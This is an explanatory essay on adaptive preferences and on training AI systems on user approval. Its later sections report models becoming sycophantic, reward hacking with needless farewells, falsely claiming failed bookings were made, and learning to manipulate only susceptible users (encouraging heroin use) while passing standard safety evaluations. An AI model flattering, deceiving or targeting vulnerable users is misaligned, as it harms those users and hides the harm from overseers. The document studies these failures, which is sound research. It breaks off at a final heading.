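In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust, without the person noticing, to what the person can get, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning. Someone who learns from experience that city life suits her will still prefer it after moving back to the country, whereas someone who has merely adapted to the city will go back to preferring the country. Elster challenged utilitarians to explain why the satisfaction of people's wants should decide what is just when a lack of options has shaped those wants.

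The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987). He argued that people who live with lasting deprivation learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to desire only what seems possible, so a measure of pleasure or desire can hide how badly off they are. Elsewhere he cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought the widows had come to accept their condition and no longer saw it as something to complain about, not that they were healthier.

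An AI that maximises reported satisfaction would treat these widows as needing almost no help. It would focus on the widowers instead, or learn from the widows that resignation produces good ratings. Ruan (2026) similarly argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that satisfying wants an AI has itself shaped is weak evidence of well-being.

Critics reply that overruling people's own accounts of their lives is disrespectful. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others often dismiss this as adaptation to misfortune. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that those who dismiss these reports assume that disability is a misfortune, and then use that assumption to discount the people who know most about it. Uma Narayan makes a related argument in *Minds of Their Own* (2002) about women who veil in a community in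 Old Delhi. Many of them dislike parts of the practice but know what they would lose by refusing and make a reasonable bargain, so she argues that they are not simply dupes of their culture.

Both sides can be right about different people, because we cannot tell from contentment alone how it came about. One could offer the contented person a real alternative and see whether she takes it. This respects her judgement more than overruling her would. Elster's comparison between learning and adapting suggests a similar check. But neither check helps much if the options are expensive or no longer possible, and a person who declines the alternative may do so because she has adapted.

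### An AI with a budget

A small calculation shows how strong the temptation to lower people's expectations could be. Suppose that a person's satisfaction equals her circumstances minus her expectations, and that an AI has a budget of 10 to raise it. Improving her circumstances costs 2 per point, and lowering her expectations costs 1 per point. She starts with circumstances of 20 and expectations of 15:

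| How the AI spends its budget | Circumstances | Expectations | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| All on circumstances | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| All on expectations | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Lowering her expectations raises her satisfaction by 10 points, compared with 5 for improving her circumstances, but leaves her with only what she had before. The AI scores highest by spending its whole budget on expectations, because each unit it moves to circumstances adds half a point and loses a full point.

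Adaptation makes the contrast larger. Frey and Stutzer report that at least two thirds of the benefit of a higher income wears off after about a year, because people's aspirations rise. If the same happened here, the 5 points gained from better circumstances would shrink to less than 2. Each lasting point would then cost at least 6, so lowering expectations would still be the better choice even if it became almost six times as expensive, provided that expectations stayed low.

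The formula is too simple to describe real people. Men in the German panel who remained unemployed for years did not lower their expectations enough to feel as satisfied as before, so some circumstances seem to reduce satisfaction however long they last. Lower expectations can also be good for someone. A perfectionist may live better in the same circumstances if she stops expecting flawless work from herself. But under the formula, helping her do this counts the same as persuading a sick widow not to expect good health.

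### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is an argument that even a perfect measure of how people feel would leave out something that matters to them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to write a great novel or make a friend, while you really floated in a tank. You could choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you would believe they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He said that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank can hardly be.

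If he is right, how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters. A person in the machine would sincerely report great satisfaction, so an AI that maximised such reports would have strong reason to connect people to it. Sumner's theory of well-being makes life satisfaction central, but counts it only if the person is informed and autonomous. Someone in the machine who believes that an imaginary friend is real is not informed, so her satisfaction would not count.

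People might also refuse simply because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has, since Nozick asks them to give up the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Even among those told they would return to life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay.

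If people cared most about reality, most of them would have chosen to leave the machine in all three cases. De Brigard's results suggest that attachment to a familiar life explains part of the intuition against the machine. They do not show that only feelings matter, since a person can value reality and still prefer the machine to a real life in prison. Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias by asking which life would be better for a stranger who had already spent time both in a machine and outside it. A large majority of his participants had refused Nozick's original offer, but opinion on the stranger's case was almost evenly split. Hedonists can add that wanting a real life does not mean benefiting from it. The thought experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that welfare consists only of feelings, but it no longer seems to refute hedonism.

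### When the number becomes a target

So far, people answering happiness surveys have had no reason to lie, and nobody has had a reason to tamper with the results. Frey and Stutzer argue that this would change if governments set out to maximise national happiness. In their model, politicians care about the population's happiness, their party's ideology and the private benefits of office, and they need enough votes to stay in power. Once voters judge them by a happiness index, politicians may find it easier to raise the index than to improve people's lives.

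Governments have manipulated other statistics. According to Frey and Stutzer, some have lowered the official unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, and several European countries used accounting tricks to meet the budget rules for joining the euro. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, think a happiness index would be easier to manipulate than most economic indicators because it records subjective answers that can't be checked against observable facts. A government could leave prisoners out of the survey and include tourists. It could follow up with people who didn't respond in prosperous districts but not in those with high unemployment, or discard very low answers as insincere. If none of this worked, it could make a different measure of happiness the official one.

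The public would also have reasons to distort the index. Frey and Gallus expect a left-wing voter under a right-wing government to report less happiness than she feels, and a supporter of the government to report more. Lying has few consequences for them beyond a bad conscience. Users of an AI assistant could have a similar incentive if it gives more of its time to dissatisfied users, because a happy user would then gain by complaining.

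The argument rests on incentives and on what happened to other statistics, and neither paper documents a government that has rigged a happiness index. It applies most directly to an AI that, like a government, can affect both people's lives and how they report on them. Frey and Gallus recommend many indicators, since a government would find it difficult to manipulate all of them at once. Frey and Stutzer would still publish national happiness figures to inform public debate, but not as a quantity to maximise.

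### What reports measure well

People's reports of their happiness contain a good deal of information when nobody has much to gain from the answers. According to the research that Frey and Stutzer summarise, people who report more happiness smile more often in company, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves. Their friends, relatives and spouses also tend to rate them as happier. Ratings stay moderately stable over time but respond to changes in a person's life, as one would hope of a measure of well-being.

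A single answer is much less reliable, because it depends partly on the person's mood and on the order and wording of the questions. In large samples, passing influences such as the weather mostly cancel out, so averages are more trustworthy. An AI assistant that asks one user about one week cannot average out these influences. Brain scans would not remove the need to ask people, because researchers originally used self-reports to calibrate them.

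Researchers mostly use survey answers to find out which conditions go with higher or lower satisfaction, so they don't need to know exactly how satisfied any one person is. Frey and Gallus recall that before this research, economists had barely considered how much losing a job reduces life satisfaction, and many regarded unemployment as mostly voluntary. The survey answers made that view hard to defend.

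## What happened when AI systems were trained on users' approval?

Chatbot users can often show that they like a reply by pressing a thumbs-up or a heart. Some companies have used this approval as a reward in training, and a few have published the results. The most familiar problem is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily, and some of the evidence for it comes from products with millions of users. A system might also learn to manipulate particular people, though the evidence for this comes mostly from simulations. There is hardly any evidence for a third possible problem, that a system might learn to change what people want in lasting ways.

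### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

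OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings make up 0.1 of the total weight, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 5.4. The flattering reply takes the lead once that share passes about 0.43. If two changes each added 0.2 to the ratings' share, either change alone would leave the honest reply ahead, but with both, the flattering reply would win by 7 to 6.5. OpenAI similarly reports that each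 part of its update had looked beneficial individually.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to different versions of a product. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update based on the users' response. A test that measures approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to win approval by flattery.

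The episode is good evidence that sycophancy can get past a large company's checks, but weaker evidence about what caused it. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked the new ratings signal, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future. This might discourage empty praise, although an AI that plans for long-term ratings can raise them by changing the people who give them.

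### Training on heart emojis

In a better-controlled test, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval. They measured approval by the Love reaction, a heart that users of Meta AI can add to a message by pressing and holding it.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The researchers therefore assembled a million examples in which hearts were much more common, at 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one. They then trained a large version of Meta's language model Llama 3 on a mixture of rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 throughout, and both rewards came from models based on expert annotators' judgements. The weight of the Love reward was 0,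 0.1 or 0.3. Finally, the researchers assigned real users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight of the Love reward | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The number of hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, which is only 97 and 280 more hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many. The larger increase is much harder to explain by chance.

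Han and colleagues write that they increased hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is a generous description of the version with the most hearts, whose helpfulness score fell by 16% and whose safety scores also fell. However, reward models produced these scores, so we can't tell from them whether users found the replies less useful.

Training a chatbot on the hearts users gave to messages made its replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, so the chatbot said them more often. It answered one greeting by saying that it had been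 nice chatting, and it responded to a string of gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The needless farewells are an example of reward hacking, which means scoring high on the training signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. Before the researchers used the Love reward as a target, it predicted very well how often users would give hearts. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not trained on it, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave them. Even after training, the version with the higher predicted score got more hearts, but a heart had become a poorer sign of a good conversation, as Goodhart's law predicts.

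Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. This suggests that hearts reflect something people value, although people also return to services that do them little good. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely react warmly to them.

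### Retraining on live conversations

Another team at Meta repeatedly retrained its chatbots on fresh conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each against its predecessor for a week. The goal was engagement, which the team measured by "breadth", roughly how regularly people used the chatbots during the week, and "depth", how much people used them if they used them at all.

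Seven of the eight releases raised both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. The process resembles the retraining loop, since the team used people's conversations with one version to train the next. But the main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team used ordinary users' reactions only to help select training examples.

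Nie and colleagues explain why they did not use predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. Users often ignore a clarifying question early in a conversation and reward the final answer, so a model trained on their ratings would learn to give long answers instead of asking. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The same pattern produced the needless farewells in the experiment with hearts.

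Annotators' judgements proved exploitable too. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user prompts, a higher rate than any successful release had achieved. Yet real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had won only 43.7% of the time in a separate comparison based on internal conversations, which was an early warning. The team concluded that it had trained the chatbot too hard against an imperfect reward model, and it now treats win rates above 65% as a danger sign. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, which the team corrected in later releases.

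A company that tests every release can catch some reward hacking. Nie and colleagues tracked many faults, including unnecessary refusals, repetitive phrases and lecturing. Over the 15 versions, the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%, while the share with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. One could call this a friendlier chatbot or a more flattering one. The report contains no measure of whether people who talked more to these characters were better off for it.

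### Do people rate highly what serves them?

Training on approval would be fairly safe if people mostly approved of what was good for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined this for advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 47% more often than human advisers did.

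Those human advisers were popular Reddit commenters and professional columnists, so their advice probably reflects American norms, and a model may differ from them without being wrong. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments to test how endorsement affects people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute, imagined being the person who had asked for advice, and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

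People who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who used the other chatbot. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. For the imagined disputes, these differences were about two points and one and a half points, respectively. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

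Whether the sycophantic chatbot served people badly depends on who was right in each dispute. The imagined disputes came from cases where the Reddit forum had blamed the person asking, so the extra confidence was probably misplaced. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had good reasons not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, which they may not have acted on. But the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, and people still preferred its advice.

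Ratings from everyday use of a chatbot show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-protecting tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

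Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations the chatbot confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and the users seemed to follow the script. Some users who sent messages the chatbot had written later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

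Sharma and colleagues then found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. These ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, and the correlation does not show that the risky features caused the approval. Risky conversations are more common on personal subjects such as relationships, where users may give more praise in general. The researchers also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer to others. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a preference model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes ranked the more disempowering reply higher.

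Asking people what they want can still work better than watching what they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm, which favoured posts likely to get clicks, replies and likes, showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. People did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers instead ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them, angry and hostile content became less common, although the new ranking may have reinforced echo chambers.

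This is a point in favour of stated preferences. People who are asked about a post can consider what they would like to see, whereas an angry reply counts as engagement even if the person is not glad to have seen the post. A heart under a chatbot's message is also a stated preference, but people give it quickly and often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Milli and colleagues did not train an algorithm repeatedly on people's answers, so their study does not show how reliable those answers would remain as a training target.

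### From flattery to targeted manipulation

A company might notice a chatbot that flatters everyone. It would be harder to notice one that behaves well with most people and manipulates only those who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated whether training on approval could produce such a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and repeated four steps:

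1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the part of the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
4. They train the model to produce more replies like the thumbs-up examples and fewer like the thumbs-down ones.

They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total:

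| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the desire |
| Help with bookings | Good news, although the booking tool always failed | Claim that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on risky actions | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
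| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. When a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether he should take heroin before a critic's visit, the trained model told him it was a great idea. It also assured an organ recipient that skipping one dose of anti-rejection medicine would probably make little difference. In follow-up experiments with therapy-style conversations, the rate of harmful replies to susceptible users reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. The researchers also ran the training on three sizes of Google's language model Gemma 2, and report that a variety of safety-trained models learned to exploit users' feedback.

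At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy, because many people with an addiction would not approve of a chatbot encouraging it. So the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model had a short description of each user and learned to encourage the susceptible ones while giving the others appropriate advice.

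In one example, a restaurant owner shouts at his staff and his wife. When he was described as receptive to feedback about his anger, the model praised him for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. When he was described as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

Another example with invented ratings shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose 98 of 100 users give sound advice an 8 and harmful encouragement a 3, while the other two give sound advice a 4 and harmful encouragement a 10. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 7.92, and one that encourages everyone gets 3.14. A chatbot that encourages only the two susceptible users gets the highest average, 8.04. A company that watched the average would see an improvement of 0.12 points and no sign of the harm.

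In another experiment, the model learned to target susceptible users without being told they were gullible. The descriptions differed only in users' favourite colour, which was red for the susceptible half and blue for the rest. The model learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible people. When users' opening messages revealed little or nothing, it could still tell many of them apart by their next reply, though less accurately. In those experiments, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

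The researchers also let the model write private notes before it replied. Some of the notes were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but much more often the model's reasoning seemed distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded. This is consistent with the idea that training can strengthen a habit of influencing people even in a system that isn't trying to raise its ratings.

### Safeguards that backfired

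Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

The other was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped claiming that it had made bookings and instead steered people away from making them. For example, one user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the model didn't mention it, but agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. In the therapy and political settings, filtering removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour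 from the borderline conversations that remained.

Standard evaluations missed most of the problem. The researchers tested the therapy models on two measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language, where a lower score is better:

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
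| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that harmed only 2% of users scored no worse than the original model on general tests. The model trained with safety examples mixed in had the best scores in the table, although it still encouraged people to harm themselves. Such tests are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer can look for the behaviour in the training conversations, but an outside evaluator usually has no access to them.

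The weakest part of the evidence is that none of the users were real. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, the booking tool failed every time, and risky actions always led to better ratings afterwards. The experiments show what training can do when some ratings reward harm, but not how often real ratings do. Williams and colleagues reply that even a very small minority of such users would be enough to produce harmful behaviour, because the model can learn to identify them. The studies of chatbot advice make it plausible that some people reward unwise validation, but taking someone's side in a quarrel is much less extreme than recommending heroin.

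Testing this on real users would be expensive and ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024), which found similar effects with real people when the stakes were lower. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. A handful of cases cannot show that the training caused this behaviour.

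Using paid annotators offers some protection against targeting. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that stores information about its users and trains on their ratings has what it needs to treat one user differently from another.

### Do people's preferences change for good?

Influenced Bob, the conspiracy theorist in the earlier example, liked what the AI did because the AI had changed him, whereas the chef already wanted permission to take heroin when he opened the conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore call what they observed "feedback gaming", and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their values.

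The conversations in their main experiments also lasted only one or two exchanges, which left the model little time to change anyone. In exploratory tests, the researchers trained the model to consider up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not increase much. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. We can therefore learn little from their results about the planning loop, in which an AI changes people to earn better ratings later.

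Studies of real people do not fill this gap. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments judged their conflicts differently after one conversation, but nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations, and the regretful users they describe had, if anything, kept or recovered their own values.

In the conversations that Claude's users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be an early sign of lasting change, perhaps because users grew more willing to hand over decisions. But different people may have been giving feedback, people may have trusted AI more, or newer models may have behaved differently.

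The other trend comes from Nie and colleagues' annotators. A reward model trained on their choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch of data, but only 57.2% of those in the October batch (guessing would get 50%). The annotators' tastes may have shifted as the chatbot changed, but the replies they were comparing had changed too. Paid annotators' tastes also may not change in the same way as ordinary users'.

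Ratings can also drift towards flattery without anyone's preferences changing. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 100 users like flattery and the other 50 like frankness. If the chatbot becomes more flattering and half of those who like frankness leave, those who like flattery will make up two thirds of the remaining 75 users. A new model trained on the remaining users' ratings will probably flatter more. Cheng and colleagues found that people are more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, which makes this kind of drift plausible.

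A long experiment could separate the two effects. A company would randomly assign people to a flattering or a frank chatbot for several months and keep in touch with those who stopped using it. Everyone would then rate the same set of unfamiliar replies. If people given the flattering chatbot rated flattery higher than people given the frank one, the chatbot would have changed their preferences. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the change had lasted.

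## Can the loop be broken by choosing whose judgement counts?

An AI gains by changing people when the changed people score the results. A designer could prevent this by having the results scored by somebody the AI has not changed, such as the person as they were before they met the AI, or as they would have become without it. The designer could also keep the same judge and limit how far ahead the AI plans. All of these repairs still rely on human judgement to define success.

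### Initial preferences and lock-in

The simplest repair is to score everything by what the person wanted at the start. In the Dynamic Reward MDP, which gives a person a separate set of scores for each cognitive state θ, the AI then maximises

E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₀) + …]

This objective is the same as the real-time objective, except that it evaluates every step using the starting state θ₀. It protects Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until the AI shows him some. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores 10 × (−100) = −1,000, while doing nothing scores 10 × 10 = 100. The AI can't earn points by winning him over, because his new preferences don't affect the score.

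But this also means that Bob can't change his mind. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that the AI will then keep feeding him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, convert him again. They call this "reward lock-in".

Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn what a user called Charlie wants, then train the chatbot in long simulated conversations to satisfy those preferences. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Many people go to therapy because they want to think differently, so a therapist who serves only the preferences they arrive with isn't much help to them.

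An AI with this objective may also prevent people's tastes from changing. In the cooking game, players come to like whatever task they do. If a player who so far enjoys only delivering plates decides to drop an onion into a pot, she will come to like handling onions and deliver fewer plates. The robot therefore has a reason to block her, even when the onion would have improved the team's score.

Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every step −10. The assistant still scores highest by turning him into a poet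 and encouraging him to remain one indefinitely, because the score uses the preferences he had before he tried it.

Derek's change of heart is a consequence of the life he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from it. Ignoring later preferences removes the reward for changing them as a means to an end, but the assistant can still be rewarded for plans that change them as a side effect. In Derek's first year as a poet, the assistant could reasonably be defended on the grounds that an ambition can be worth more than happiness. That defence is harder to accept after he has asked to stop every day for twenty years.

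### Eight possible rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to who should judge the AI. The table shows what the AI does under each notion in three of their examples. Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious. In the third example, a recommender can offer a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first but loses the reader's trust.

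| Rule | Who judges | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
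| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their judgement develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait until the reader loses trust |
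| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward relies on hindsight, which often improves people's judgement. Ordinary training on human feedback resembles this, since raters usually judge a reply after reading it. But final reward gives an AI more freedom to influence people than the real-time rule does, because the person's earlier views don't count. Converting Bob raises the AI's total reward from the third step on under the real-time rule, but after a single step under final reward, because Bob judges that step after the AI has converted him.

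The natural shifts rule is meant to avoid lock-in by using the judgement the person would have developed without the AI. If Charlie would have outgrown his unhealthy thinking anyway, the chatbot has to adapt to that change. But if he would never have questioned it alone, the rule doesn't reward the chatbot for helping him to do so. The rule also favours clickbait, because a reader who had never seen any would still trust the headlines and click on them every time. It doesn't help Derek either, since without the AI he would have stayed ambitious and never learned what a poet's life is like.

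Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from changing how a person's judgement develops, a rule under which a tutor or therapist could hardly work. It gives acceptable answers in all three examples, but in most of the cases Carroll and colleagues consider, it permits only the default of doing nothing.

A privileged reward comes from whichever version of the person the designer considers the right judge. For example, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody can interview such a person, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever put a real person into the required state of mind. Even with a chosen judge, the AI can still change the person into someone who disagrees with that judge, as it does with Derek.

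The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own. It allows only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every version of the person the AI's actions could bring about would expect at least as much from the policy as from doing nothing. It then picks an allowed policy that no other allowed policy beats, meaning no alternative is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

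In effect, every version of a person can veto a policy. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores doing nothing at 100 points. He scores a policy that shows him a single conspiracy theory at −100 + 9 × 10 = −10, which is lower, so he vetoes it. But suppose a woman wants swimming lessons and would still be glad of them once she could swim. Both versions of her approve, so the AI may teach her, even though the lessons will change what she enjoys.

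Versions of a person that only the AI would ever create also get a veto. If the AI could make the woman terrified of water, the terrified version of her could veto the lessons too. The more ways an AI can change people, the more versions of them it must satisfy, so a very powerful AI might be allowed to do almost nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple, and one failure does not show that a rule would fail in most real products. The constrained rule might suit a news recommender, where doing nothing could mean showing the newest stories. A single rule would be much harder to find for a general assistant, which has to help with news, ambitions and health. The researchers also assumed that the AI knew all of a person's possible judgements, which real developers would have to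 estimate.

### Shorter planning horizons

Some researchers recommend that an AI plan less far ahead to prevent manipulation, while others have found harmful influence that disappears only when the AI plans further ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, both can be right, because the planning horizon affects influence in several ways.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps. If training scores every conversation separately, an AI can't learn a strategy that needs ten conversations to lower someone's expectations. But it also can't learn to teach a difficult subject over ten conversations. Influence that fits within the horizon may still come too late to be worthwhile, as in Bob's case.

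However, an AI with a short horizon can also miss the later harm its influence causes. Suppose a news story earns 2 points, while clickbait earns 3 but makes the reader ignore whatever comes next. An AI that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. An AI that looks two steps ahead chooses news, because two news stories earn 2 + 2 = 4 points, while starting with clickbait earns 3 + 0 = 3. Flattery that makes someone feel better at once can also earn points within a single step, and a longer horizon will not discourage it if the user never regrets it.

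Derek's assistant encourages him to write even under the myopic rule, because his present self approves of the next step towards becoming a poet. A short horizon also doesn't stop the retraining loop, because the loop doesn't depend on planning. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted, since developers may train and select it in ways that reward long-term effects.

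### Learning goals without steering them

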